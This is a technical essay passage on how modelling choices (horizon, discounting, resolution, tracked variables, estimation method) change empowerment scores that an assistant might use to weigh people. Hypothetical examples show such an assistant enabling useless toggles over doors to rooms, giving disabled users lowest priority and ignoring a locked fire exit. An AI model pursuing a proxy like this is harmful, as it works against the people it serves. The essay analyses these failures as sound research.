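Ben's score grows linearly because each new symbol doubles the number of possible records. On the open floor, the number of squares Ana can reach grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so her score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the closed room, she can reach all 100 squares within 18 steps, and from then on her score stays at log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

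At six steps Ana can reach 85 squares on the open floor and Ben can leave 64 records, so she leads by 6.41 bits to 6. At seven steps, with nothing else changed, she can reach 113 squares and he can leave 128 records, so he leads by 7 bits to 6.82. When Ben overtakes her also depends on the action set. He does so at six steps if Ana can't stand still, and at five if she can and he can also pause. In the closed room, he overtakes her at four steps.

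Dividing each score by the number of steps doesn't remove the crossing, because it doesn't change which score is higher at any given horizon. Counting whole paths instead of end points does remove it, since Ana then reaches her ceiling of 2.32 bits per step and leads Ben by the same ratio at every horizon. But almost all of that lead comes from different routes to the same places, and whether a route should count as an outcome is a separate decision.

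A very short or very long horizon can hide differences in how much control a person has. At one step, Ana has 2.32 bits in the middle of a cell three squares wide, the same as on the open floor. At five steps, she has 3.17 bits in the cell and 5.93 on the floor. This supports the view in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) that several steps give a fuller measure of control than one. But Salge and colleagues point out that if the horizon is too long, an agent in a small maze can reach every square from every other, so all positions get the same score. An assistant that looked a hundred steps ahead would see no benefit in clearing an obstacle that forces Ana to take a ten-step detour, because she can reach every square in time anyway.

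An agent like Ben, for whom every action sequence produces a different outcome, also has the same empowerment score everywhere. Salge and colleagues call the general problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful and well informed that nothing they do changes their options.

### What a longer horizon does to the assistant's choices

Doubling the horizon exactly doubles Ben's score. On the open floor, it adds 1.77 bits to Ana's score when the horizon goes from three steps to six and 1.93 bits when it goes from ten to twenty, and the increase approaches 2 bits as the horizon grows. Lengthening the horizon by a given factor therefore multiplies Ben's score by that factor but adds a roughly fixed number of bits to Ana's, and the aggregation rules respond differently to these two kinds of change.

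Suppose the assistant adds up Ana's and Ben's scores and can either teach Ana to move diagonally or give Ben a third symbol. With a horizon of one step, Ana would gain 0.85 bits and Ben 0.58, so the assistant would help Ana. With two steps, Ana would gain 0.94 bits and Ben 1.17, so the assistant would help Ben. Ben's advantage keeps growing as the horizon gets longer.

Under Heitzig and Potham's rule P with ξ = 1, the choice changes in the opposite direction, so the assistant would help Ben at every horizon up to eight steps and Ana from nine steps on. At those longer horizons, Ben's recorded score is so much higher than Ana's that the rule gives his gains little weight. At twenty steps, a small gain in bits counts about 1,250 times as much for Ana as for Ben.

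This matters outside toy worlds because some people's actions accumulate, while other people's actions mostly replace their earlier ones. A bookkeeper's entries all stay in the ledger, but a courier's location at five o'clock shows little about where the van went that morning. With a long horizon, a sum would favour improving the bookkeeper's work and P would favour improving the courier's, unless the model also tracked what the courier delivered.

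### Discounting

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is an alternative to a sharp cut-off. It multiplies whatever happens t steps ahead by γᵗ, so later steps gradually count for less. Belikov describes a reward of this kind for artificial agents. It is the expected sum of the mutual information between each action and the next state, discounted by how far ahead the action lies.

If Ana and Ben choose evenly among their actions, she gets 2.32 bits at every step on the open floor and he gets 1. Dividing these figures by 1 − γ gives the discounted totals, which are 23.2 bits and 10 bits when γ is 0.9. This formula has no crossing point, because it scores each step separately and doesn't count how many different places Ana could end up. But someone still has to choose γ, and raising it to 0.95 for Ben alone would double his total.

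Heitzig and Potham's measure of attainable goals instead multiplies the probability of reaching each goal by a discount factor, γ, for every step of delay. They suggest squaring each discounted probability before adding them up and taking the logarithm. Their formula allows each person to have a separate γ. Suppose Ana and Ben can each reach the same number of goals, with certainty, in exactly ten steps. If her γ is 0.99 and his is 0.9, the discounted probability of each goal is 0.90 for her and 0.35 for him, and with squaring he has 2.75 bits less than she does.

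That difference is an offset. Under P with ξ = 1, it makes Ben's bits count 6.7 times as much as Ana's, although both can do the same things. An assistant that estimated γ from behaviour would therefore give extra weight to people who seem impatient.

The axiom about delays doesn't prevent this problem, just as it didn't prevent the offset for ink. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham aim for comparability across people by defining every goal as an event that either happens or doesn't. This puts all the values between 0 and 1, but the same event at the same delay can still have different values for people with different discount factors. One simple remedy is to set γ to 1 over a fixed period, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do in their worked examples, though the period must then be chosen instead of γ.

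### Measuring people's speed with a pointer

Perhaps experiments could settle the action set and the time step together. If we knew how many bits per second a person can convey through their actions, we could multiply that rate by the length of the horizon and use the result as the ceiling on their empowerment. Researchers have measured such rates since the 1950s.

The longest tradition starts from Fitts's law, which relates the time it takes to move to a target to the target's distance and width. The standard measure for computer pointing devices is throughput:

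throughput = log₂(d/w + 1) ÷ movement time.

Here d is the distance and w is the effective width, which is 4.133 times the standard deviation of the points where the person clicks. Someone who moves 700 pixels in half a second, with an effective width of 100 pixels, scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits per movement, or 6 bits per second.

Throughput depends heavily on the device. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou, 2026), 48 people without disabilities used both a mouse and a headband that picks up muscle, eye and faint brain signals from the forehead. With targets along a line, they averaged 6.03 bits per second with the mouse and 0.35 with the headband, a seventeenfold difference. With targets in a circle, the averages were 5.17 and 0.43, a twelvefold difference. Some of the gap probably reflects practice, since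 the participants were experienced computer users who had never used such a headband.

Smaller details, such as the position of a mouse's sensor, also affect throughput. In *Optimal Sensor Position for a Computer Mouse* (2020), average throughput was 6.03 bits per second with the sensor in the best position for each user and 5.80 with it in the middle of the mouse. Researchers also haven't agreed on one formula for throughput. *A Feedback Information-Theoretic Transmission Scheme (FITTS) for Modeling Trajectory Variability* (2018) notes that competing formulas behave differently, and that Fitts first stated his law as a vague analogy with Claude Shannon's formula for channel capacity.

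Researchers have nevertheless used these rates to compare people. Pino and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, with both disabled and non-disabled participants, that supported comparing groups on the same task. The restriction to the same task matters because differences in throughput can also come from the equipment. If two people use the same mouse on the same targets, a difference reflects something about them, but if one of them uses a headband instead, it may mostly reflect the equipment.

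For empowerment, however, equipment is part of what a person can do, so someone who can only use the headband does have less influence over a computer. If we took the averages along a line as ceilings, a mouse user would have 362 bits per minute and a headband user 21. Suppose each would reach their ceiling but for a software fault that wastes a tenth of their bits. Repairing the fault would give the mouse user 36 bits per minute and the headband user 2, so an assistant that adds up bits would repair the mouse user's software first. Even if the measured rates are accurate, using them as person-specific scale factors would give disabled users the lowest priority.

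### Rates for brain–computer interfaces

Researchers who build brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands, usually report an information transfer rate. It assumes that a person picks one of N equally likely targets, that the system gets the choice right with probability P, and that errors are spread evenly over the other targets. The bits per selection are

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)].

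Dividing B by the time per selection gives the rate. With 36 symbols and 90% accuracy, B is 5.17 − 0.14 − 0.85 = 4.19 bits. At ten seconds per selection, the rate is 25 bits per minute. If the same person used a grid of four symbols with the same accuracy and speed, B would be 1.37 bits and the rate would drop to 8 bits per minute.

We therefore can't use the formula to find the size of a person's action set, because N is one of its inputs. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* shows this for a system with 36 symbols, where each selection carries 5.17 bits at perfect accuracy, a figure determined only by the size of the grid. *Comparison metrics and power trade-offs for BCI motor decoding circuit design* found that, across the systems it examined, the rate depended almost entirely on how many options a system offered and how often it made a decision, and little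 on accuracy.

The assumptions can also produce perverse rankings. Speier, Arnold and Pouratian (2013), in *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, showed that a user who makes and corrects mistakes can score higher than one who types the same text without any. Suppose two people each take ten minutes to type ten characters on a 36-symbol grid. One makes no mistakes, so ten selections at 5.17 bits each give 5.17 bits per minute. The other makes five mistakes and needs two extra selections to fix each one, one to delete and one to retype. That is 20 selections at 75% accuracy, and the formula gives 6.15 bits per minute. When Speier and colleagues re-evaluated eleven published studies, the results of six varied with the choice of metric.

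*Autonomous Parameter Adjustment for SSVEP-Based BCIs with a Novel BCI Wizard* reports individual scores for 61 people who spelled the same phrase by looking at one of four flickering boxes. One participant reached 29.5 bits per minute and another 9.7. Because both spelled the same phrase with the same number of boxes, we can conclude that the first was much better at using this system. The scores don't measure what either could do with a different system or with their hands.

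### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a broader estimate, based on measurements from typing, speech, memory contests, video games and laboratory tasks, that people operate at about 10 bits per second. For example, an advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

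This figure would be an attractive common ceiling if it applied to everyone, but the rates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The rate for speech is 13 or 39, depending on how far one allows for redundancy. Many of the entries come from champions and experts. Zheng and Meister treat the numbers as rough estimates and use them to compare tasks, species and machines, which doesn't require knowing whether one person has 8 bits per second and another 12.

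The typist's rate also measures something different from empowerment. It is the rate at which someone copying a manuscript passes on information already on the page, calculated using the statistics of ordinary English. Empowerment depends on every string the typist could produce, including gibberish. With 26 letters and a space, ten keystrokes per second would allow up to 47.5 bits per second. The real maximum is lower because, as Zheng and Meister note, typists slow down sharply on random text, and it can't be worked out from the typist's rate of 10 bits per second.

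A deeper difficulty, which Zheng and Meister discuss, is that the entropy of behaviour depends on how finely an observer divides it up, for instance whether they record someone scratching a toe in microns or in centimetres. A task determines which differences count. For a typist, pressing a different key is a different action, while pressing the same key a millisecond later is noise. But empowerment is meant to be defined without reference to a task, and a modeller who takes the action set from a typing experiment makes it depend on one.

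Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, accepted the low estimate for conscious tasks but told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and fixed interfaces, so we still don't know whether the brain forms plans faster than the body can express them.

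Even a perfectly measured, universal rate wouldn't make the scores comparable, because it would set only their upper limit. If Ben could write ten binary digits per second, he would have 600 bits after a minute. Ana, taking one step per second, would have 12.84 bits, and measuring her actions more accurately wouldn't bring her score near 600.

### One horizon for everyone or one for each person

Using the same horizon for everyone at least prevents the modeller from deciding a comparison by looking further ahead for one person. For example, if Ben got six steps while Ana kept three, he would lead by 6 bits to 4.64. The horizon should be set in clock time, because the same number of steps covers different periods when people's steps differ in length.

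The model can use a common horizon and still represent several differences between people that seem to call for separate horizons. A slow person gets fewer actions per hour. Death before the end of the period can be represented as a state in which no action has any effect. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues handle episodes that end early in a similar way, by repeating the final state until the period is over.

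The best argument for separate horizons is that people's actions take effect at different speeds, and no single horizon captures both fast and slow effects well. A forester's planting decisions make little difference within a year, so a thirty-year horizon would capture their influence better. But a resident of a small care home may be able to reach every room by tomorrow, even with a slow lift. If the model tracks only which room the resident is in, repairing the lift would raise their score at a five-minute horizon but not at a thirty-year one, because they could reach the same rooms by then anyway.

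Limits on computation can also unintentionally give people different horizons. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by |A|, which limits the horizon in practice. If a program can examine at most a million sequences per person, it can look 19 steps ahead for Ben but only eight for Ana, because she has more actions. He would then have 19 bits and she would have 7.18. A designer who wants a common horizon has to set it by the person who requires the most computation.

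Designers who can't justify one horizon could compute the scores at several common ones and check whether the assistant's decision changes. If the choice is between diagonal moves for Ana and a third symbol for Ben, summing the scores favours Ben at every horizon of two steps or more, so the exact length hardly matters. Under P, the decision depends on whether the horizon is eight or nine steps, so a designer would need a good reason for choosing one over the other before relying on the result.

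## Choosing outcomes and their resolution

After fixing Ana's and Ben's actions, time steps and horizon, a modeller still has to decide what counts as an outcome. The modeller chooses which variables to track, such as Ana's position or Ben's record, and the resolution, which is how finely the model distinguishes each variable's values. Either choice can add bits to one person's score and none to another's.

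### Merging outcomes

A lower resolution treats some outcomes that differ as the same. It can never raise anyone's empowerment, because of a basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let A be a person's actions, Y the detailed outcome and Z a coarser version that depends only on Y. Then

I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;Y).

Anyone who knows Y can work out Z, so Y and Z together carry exactly as much information about A as Y alone. They also carry at least as much as Z alone, since learning Y as well can't reduce what we know on average. So Z carries at most as much as Y. This is true for every way of choosing actions, so it is also true of the maximum.

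Merging outcomes can change a score a lot. If the model records only how many 1s Ben has written, he has four possible outcomes after three steps, which gives him 2 bits instead of 3. After sixty steps he has 61 outcomes and 5.93 bits, compared with 60 bits when the model records the whole sequence. His score grew linearly with the horizon only because the modeller tracked the order of the symbols.

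Splitting an outcome adds bits only if the person has some influence over which part occurs. For example, splitting "lamp on" into "on with a moth nearby" and "on without a moth" leaves the capacity unchanged if moths come and go at random.

The inequality limits scores but not gains. Suppose Ana is in a room of 25 squares and the assistant can open a closet of one square. Opening it gives her 26 squares, a gain of 0.057 bits. If the model records only which room she is in, she goes from one outcome to two and gains a whole bit. Recording only the room lowers her score both with and without the closet, but it makes the gain almost 18 times as large, so an assistant with this model would put a lot of effort into opening closets.

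### Dividing the floor more finely

In Ana's original model, she steps between the centres of squares, so drawing finer lines on the floor wouldn't give her any new places to stop. But a real person can stop anywhere. The table shows Ana's score if she can reach every point of a room five metres by five, while Ben still has his eight records. The last column gives the weight of a small gain in bits for Ben, relative to the same gain for Ana, under Heitzig and Potham's rule P with ξ = 1.

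| Side of each square | Outcomes for Ana | Ana's bits | Ben's bits | Ben's weight per bit relative to Ana's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m (the whole room) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.125 |
| 1 m | 25 | 4.64 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 50 cm | 100 | 6.64 | 3 | 12.5 |
| 25 cm | 400 | 8.64 | 3 | 50 |
| 10 cm | 2,500 | 11.29 | 3 | 312.5 |

Halving the side of each square gives four times as many squares, which adds 2 bits to Ana's score, or about 2 bits if the walls don't line up with the grid. It adds nothing to Ben's, because his record consists of separate symbols. If the model records only which room Ana is in, and she can't leave the room within the horizon, her score is zero. An assistant using that model would therefore measure no loss if someone tied her to a chair.

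As long as Ana's options all lie on a floor, the extra bits are a constant offset, so they don't change the priorities a sum gives. But the number of extra bits depends on how many dimensions a person can move in. Halving the resolution length adds one bit for someone who moves along a line, two for someone who moves on a floor and three for someone who can also choose a height. Suppose Ana's wheelchair runs on a five-metre rail, and the assistant could free it to cover the whole room, which is five metres square. With one-metre divisions, she would go from 5 positions to 25 and gain 2.32 bits. With ten-centimetre divisions, she would go from 50 to 2,500 and gain 5.64 bits. A sum would therefore give freeing the wheelchair more than twice the priority at the finer resolution, even if the modeller used the same resolution for everyone.

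The position of the grid can matter too. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, while the model rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.0, every move leaves it at a position that rounds to 1, so it has no empowerment. At 1.5, one direction leads to 1 and the other to 2, so it has one bit. The line is the same everywhere, so the difference comes entirely from the rounding. An assistant that used such a model for people could raise their scores by moving their chairs to the boundaries between cells.

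Some methods choose the divisions from data, making them narrow where observations are common and wide where they are rare. Salge and colleagues warn that the divisions must stay the same across all measurements being compared. Fitting the divisions separately to each person would break this condition. If the model split a traveller's usual range and a housebound person's into 16 equally common regions each, and each person could reach all of their own regions, both would have 4 bits of empowerment.

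### Why a continuous model needs noise

As the squares shrink, Ana's score grows without limit. Salge and colleagues explain that a noiseless continuous model has infinite capacity, except in special cases, because a real number can hold unlimited information. If Ana could choose her position with perfect precision, she could encode the text of a whole library in its decimal places.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a simulation gives a finite answer that isn't meaningful. If every sequence of actions ends in a slightly different place, the score rises to the logarithm of the number of sequences. Ana's 125 sequences would then give her 6.97 bits after three steps, however small the differences between their end points.

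Bits like these may be no use to her. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) studies how well an agent can adapt when it learns what the world rewards. In worlds with a finite number of states, the paper proves that high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt, provided the possible rewards show no bias towards particular states. In continuous worlds, however, a state can have unlimited empowerment and give the agent arbitrarily little ability to adapt. For example, someone who can move a finger only within one millimetre, but with perfect precision, has infinitely many bits, yet a reward that changes smoothly with the finger's position will hardly vary over that millimetre.

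To get a finite score, a modeller assumes some noise in the outcome. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning for mobile agents, works this out for an agent whose actions would otherwise have exact results. If the noise is small and normally distributed with standard deviation ε, the capacity in one dimension is approximately

max h(outcome) − log₂(ε√(2πe)) bits,

where h is differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy. Halving ε adds one bit per dimension, just as halving the squares did.

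*C-STEP* drops the noise term and uses differential entropy alone, because the term is the same in every state and so doesn't affect which states have the highest empowerment. This is harmless for one agent choosing where to go. But in a comparison of two people, the term is an offset that differs between them if the modeller assumes different noise for each or gives them different numbers of dimensions.

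Dropping the term also makes the score depend on the unit of length. Ana's room has an area of 25 square metres, so the differential entropy of a position spread evenly over it is log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. The same area is 269 square feet, which gives 8.07 bits. A patch half a metre on each side gives −2 bits in metres. Empowerment seemed easy to compare between people partly because it didn't depend on the unit, and this version does. Ben's record isn't measured in units of length, so we have no basis for choosing which of Ana's numbers to compare with his 3 bits.

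### The Gaussian formula

Noise alone doesn't keep the capacity finite. If Ana can push an object as hard as she likes, she can make any amount of noise negligible, so the model also needs a limit on the strength of her actions. The usual limit applies to their average square, which engineers call power. If the outcome is proportional to her action plus normally distributed noise, the capacity is

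½·log₂(1 + S) bits.

Here S is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the largest variance her actions can produce in the outcome divided by the variance of the noise. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that they limit the average square because this makes the problem tractable, and that other limits would probably suit real robots better.

When S is 1, the capacity is half a bit. Halving the noise's standard deviation divides its variance by four, which raises S to 4 and the capacity to 1.16 bits, a gain of 0.66. When S is 255, the capacity is 4 bits, and the same change raises S to 1,020 and adds almost one bit. When S is only 0.01, it raises the capacity from 0.007 bits to 0.028, nearly four times as much. Changing the assumed noise level therefore adds nearly the same number of bits for everyone with a lot of influence, but multiplies the capacity of people with very little influence by nearly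 the same factor. Constant offsets don't distort a sum, so errors in the noise level mainly distort it when it includes people with little influence.

Doubling the strength of someone's actions has the same effect on S as halving the noise. Suppose Ana has an S of 255 and Ben has an S of 1, and the assistant can double the strength of one person's actions. A sum favours Ana, because she would gain 1 bit and Ben would gain only 0.66. The logarithm usually makes a sum favour people with few options, but here noise hides part of the weaker person's improvement. P with ξ = 1 would favour Ben, because his term 2^(−I) would fall from 0.71 to 0.45, while Ana's would fall only from 0.063 to 0.031.

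Most people can affect more than one thing at once. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for this case when actions are weak enough that their effects are roughly proportional to their size. It separates the outcome into independent directions, each with its own sensitivity to the agent's actions. The agent divides its limited power among these directions, and the capacity is the sum of the Gaussian formula over all of them. Water-filling finds the best division, which gives most power to the most sensitive directions and may give none to the least sensitive.

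The power limit restricts how much adding variables can raise a person's score. If Ana has enough power for an S of 4 in one direction, she has 1.16 bits. If the model tracks a second, equally sensitive direction, she can split her power to get an S of 2 in each, for a total of 1.58 bits. With more such directions, her score approaches 2.89 bits but never exceeds it. However, this ceiling depends on how much noise the modeller assumes in each direction. If the modeller assumed very little noise in some trivial variable, water-filling would allocate most of her power to that variable.

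### Agents that disturb each other

So far, Ana and Ben have acted separately. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues extend the Gaussian method to agents that affect one another. They give each agent its own strength limit, observation noise and sensor, which selects the parts of the agent's future state that count as its outcome. The other agents' actions count as additional noise. Each agent's best way of dividing its power depends on what the others do, so the program recalculates the agents' choices in turn until none of them can improve its own score alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

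As an illustration, imagine that Ana and Ben stand on platforms joined by a spring. Ana's actions can move her platform with a variance of 15, and the observation noise has a variance of 1. On her own she has an S of 15 and 2 bits. If Ben's movements add interference with a variance of 4, her S falls to 15/5 = 3 and her score to 1 bit. Halving the standard deviation of the observation noise would have added 0.97 bits when she was alone, but with Ben there it adds only 0.09. The modeller's guess about observation noise therefore matters less when most of the noise comes from other people. (The interference in this method comes from the spread of actions that maximises Ben's own score, whether or not he ever acts that way.)

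The main experiment with two agents used a pair of pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn its own pendulum's hinge, and its sensor read that pendulum's angle. When each agent maximised its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the upright position. Both then had high empowerment, though generally less than in very unequal pairs.

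Shah and colleagues also had one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. The helped agent then reached the upright position at many more combinations of strengths, including some where it could not have done so alone. This shows that a helper can compensate for a difference in strength, but not how much empowerment the helper should give up, because the method gives each agent a separate score and has no rule for combining the scores.

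That question is harder in larger groups. In the same paper's simulation of a flock of 100 agents, 99 tried to raise the empowerment of one leader. The leader's score rose, but the followers gave up their own freedom of direction by lining up with one another while the leader moved against them. In another simulation, 125 agents each pursued their own empowerment over their heading and split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In earlier research, agents that tried to keep many different visual scenes available to them flew together in one direction. Shah and colleagues conclude from this contrast that the choice of sensor matters.

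### Which variables to track

Tracking Ben's eight inks added 3 bits to his score. An independent variable with m values adds log₂ m bits if the person fully controls it, even if it is trivial. If Ana can turn her hat to any of 16 angles as she walks, tracking the angle would add 4 bits to her score.

The added bits can depend on where a person is. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv placed an agent with Ana's five actions on an open floor with a box it could push. When the outcome was only the agent's position, it had 5.93 bits of empowerment over five steps wherever it stood. When the outcome also included the box's position, its empowerment ranged from 5.93 bits far from the box to 7.79 bits close to it. The maximum corresponds to about 221 combinations of positions, compared with 61 positions for the agent alone. The agent could do the same things in both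 cases. An assistant that tracked the box would have a reason to bring Ana to it, while one that tracked only her position would not.

Tracking the box made no difference when the agent couldn't move it. Empowerment was between 5.86 and 5.93 bits either way, slightly lower near the box because it blocked some paths. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) reports the related result that features an agent's actions can't affect don't change which actions empowerment selects.

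A variable that nobody controls can raise a score if it explains some of the noise. The unreliable lamp gives its owner only 0.53 bits because it sometimes does the opposite of what the switch is set to do. Suppose this happens exactly when the voltage drops. If the outcome includes the voltage as well as the lamp's state, we can always work out how the owner set the switch, so the capacity is 1 bit. Including the voltage in one person's model would therefore add 0.47 bits to their score without giving them any more control over the lamp.

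People who build empowerment-seeking agents already use judgement to choose which variables count as outcomes. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent can get a high score by disturbing variables that are controllable but meaningless. They trained an agent in a version of Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, and counted only the agent's inventory as its outcome. They left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over them would include the ability to make oneself sick. The agent collected materials, built tools and typically completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of its kind.

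They also varied the outcome, using a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. When the outcome included all 42 variables, such as joint angles and positions, the robot learned to go to the centre of the arena, where it had the most room to move. When the outcome included only the ball's position, the robot went to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions. One version of their method failed when the outcome included many continuous variables, because the agent learned to make tiny movements that scored highly but achieved nothing. They therefore also judged their agents by other measures, such as distance from the ball.

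These restrictions worked because the designers knew which parts of a small game mattered. Doing the same for Ana and Ben would require judging what matters to each of them, a judgment that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. Using the same list of variables for everyone doesn't avoid the problem. If the list includes the settings of household devices, people with more devices get more bits, and under P their other gains count for less.

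### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case in which trivial variables make an assistant choose the worst available option. A person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and has four possible goals, each to enter a particular room. A board also has seven toggles that are irrelevant to every goal. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a toggle or wait. A robot decides whether the doors or the toggles work.

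If the toggles work, the person has eight distinct actions at each step, because they can flip any of the seven toggles or wait. (Trying a blocked door has the same effect as waiting.) Three steps allow 8³ = 512 different histories, which is 9 bits, even though the person can't reach any of the four rooms.

If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step and must then stay there. That makes twelve histories, and waiting throughout makes a thirteenth, so the score is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. The person can now reach every goal with certainty. A robot that maximises empowerment would still enable the toggles, because doing so scores 5.30 bits more.

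This formula counts whole histories, which favors the board, but the robot would make the same choice if the model counted only end points. Within three steps, the person could leave the board in 64 configurations by changing up to three toggles, which gives 6 bits. With working doors, they could end in the hub or one of the four rooms, which gives 2.32 bits.

The example doesn't need many toggles. If we count histories, two toggles give 27, or 4.75 bits, which is more than the doors give. In general, T steps with m toggles give T·log₂(m + 1) bits, whereas N rooms give log₂(NT + 1). The gap grows without limit as the modeller adds toggles or steps. *The Geometry of Empowerment* contains a theorem with a similar implication for cases where some kinds of reward are more likely than others. In those cases, a state can have high empowerment but give no ability to adapt to the reward.

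Philosophers disagree about whether trivial options make anyone freer, but few would say that this person is better off with the toggles than with the doors. If the model tracked only the person's location, the toggles would add no bits and the robot would open the doors. That solution requires knowing that the person's goals are about rooms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead use a chain of inequalities to connect empowerment to a measure of attainable goals, and find that high empowerment alone does not guarantee that people can reach their goals.

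### Whose outcomes count for whom

When several people share a world, the modeller must also decide whether each person's outcomes include only their own circumstances or everything in that world. If Ana's outcome is only her own position, her score leaves out any influence she has over boxes, lamps or other people. If it is the state of the whole world, her score includes her power to interfere with Ben.

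Suppose the assistant can connect the switch for Ben's bedroom lamp to either Ben's wall or Ana's. If each person's score tracks the whole world, whoever gets the switch gains a bit. The sum of their scores is the same either way, so an assistant that maximises it has no reason to prefer Ben. If each person's score tracks only their own belongings, the switch would give Ben a bit and Ana nothing, so the assistant gives it to Ben. In Shah and colleagues' paper, each agent's empowerment also covers only its own states. Shah and colleagues note that empowerment could in principle measure influence over others too, and leave this for future work.

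Tracking only a person's own belongings therefore requires the modeller to decide what belongs to whom. This is easy for a bedroom lamp but harder for a thermostat, a shared garden or a public road. This restriction can also leave out legitimate influence. A teacher's work mostly affects what other people know, so a model that tracked only the teacher's own circumstances would count little of that influence.

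When people share something, their scores also depend on what the modeller assumes the others will do. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a switch that reverses the state of a hall lamp. If we calculate each person's score assuming the other leaves the lamp alone, both have 1 bit, and the sum is 2 bits for a lamp with only two states. If we instead assume that the other presses their switch at random half the time, neither can influence the lamp's final state, and the sum is zero. An assistant that adds up scores would install the lamp under the first assumption but have no reason to under the second.

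## Choosing how to estimate the bits

Once a modeller has fixed the actions, the horizon and the outcomes, Ana and Ben each have a definite empowerment score, but two teams using the same model can still report different scores. One might compute the channel capacity exactly, while the other measures the influence that shows up in people's actual behaviour, or uses a quantity that is quicker to compute but isn't in bits. Estimates from recorded behaviour also have errors, which can be larger for one person than for another.

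### Calculating capacity exactly

In a deterministic world, counting outcomes gives the exact capacity. In a noisy one, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut invented independently. It needs a table giving the probability of each outcome for each action sequence. Salge and colleagues set out the steps for empowerment:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
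2. Use these probabilities and the table to work out p(s), the overall probability of each outcome s.
3. For each sequence a, compute d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a)/p(s)], which measures how far its outcomes differ from the overall mix.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2^d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the average of d(a), which is the current estimate of the capacity, barely changes.

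Suppose "off" always turns Ben's lamp off, but "on" works only half the time. If he chooses each action half the time, the lamp ends up on a quarter of the time, d is 0.415 bits for "off" and 0.208 for "on", and the average is 0.311. The first update lowers the probability of "on" from 0.5 to 0.464, because that action is less distinctive, and the estimate rises to 0.317. Further rounds bring the probability of "on" down to 0.4 and the estimate up to the true capacity of 0.322 bits. Stopping early does little harm, because a team can see how far off its estimate might be: the capacity always lies between the average of d(a) and its largest value.

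For a fixed table, the search for the maximum is a convex problem, as *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels* (2026) notes, although Heitzig and Potham call it non-convex, which would mean it could settle on a false peak. Because the problem is convex, every team that runs the algorithm to the end should get the same answer, provided each action starts with a nonzero probability. The updates only multiply these probabilities, so an action that starts at zero stays there, and a team that started from Ana's observed habits would leave out everything she has never done.

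The main obstacle is the size of the table. Ana's would have about 95 trillion rows at a horizon of twenty steps.

### Measuring what people actually do

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates effective empowerment, which doesn't maximise over the ways a person could choose actions, because an assistant only has examples of how people behave now. The score therefore depends on how often a person chooses each action.

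Suppose Ben has two actions with two distinct results, so his capacity is 1 bit. A modeller then lists one of the actions three times under different names. The capacity is still 1 bit, but assuming that Ben chooses evenly among the four entries gives the two results probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and an estimate of only 0.81 bits. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts from the same estimate and corrects it in one round, by lowering each copy's probability to 1/6 and raising the other action's to 1/2. Over twenty such choices, the uncorrected error would make Ben's total 3.8 bits too low. The error multiplies the estimate by 0.81, but only for people whose lists contain these duplicates.

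If the team uses Ben's recorded choices instead of assuming even ones, duplicates no longer affect the estimate, but his habits do. Suppose Ana could leave her house by a back door but never does. Locking it could lower her capacity but wouldn't change her effective empowerment, so an assistant that raises effective empowerment would have no reason to leave the door unlocked. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents the focus on actual behaviour as an advantage, since it favours the states people want to reach over all possible states. That is a good reason to ignore a board of useless toggles, but not a door Ana might need in a fire.

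Even teams that agree on effective empowerment can report different totals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds up the mutual information at every future step, discounted by γ. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) averages it over the situations an agent encounters. Disempower-Grid, the test suite in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, averages empowerment over simulated runs. If every action carries half a bit and γ is 0.9, the discounted sum is 5 bits and the average is 0.5. Many programs also use natural logarithms, which give results in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). These differences multiply everyone's score by the same number, so they don't change which choice gives the highest sum, but under Heitzig and Potham's rule P they act like a change in ξ.

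### Quicker substitutes

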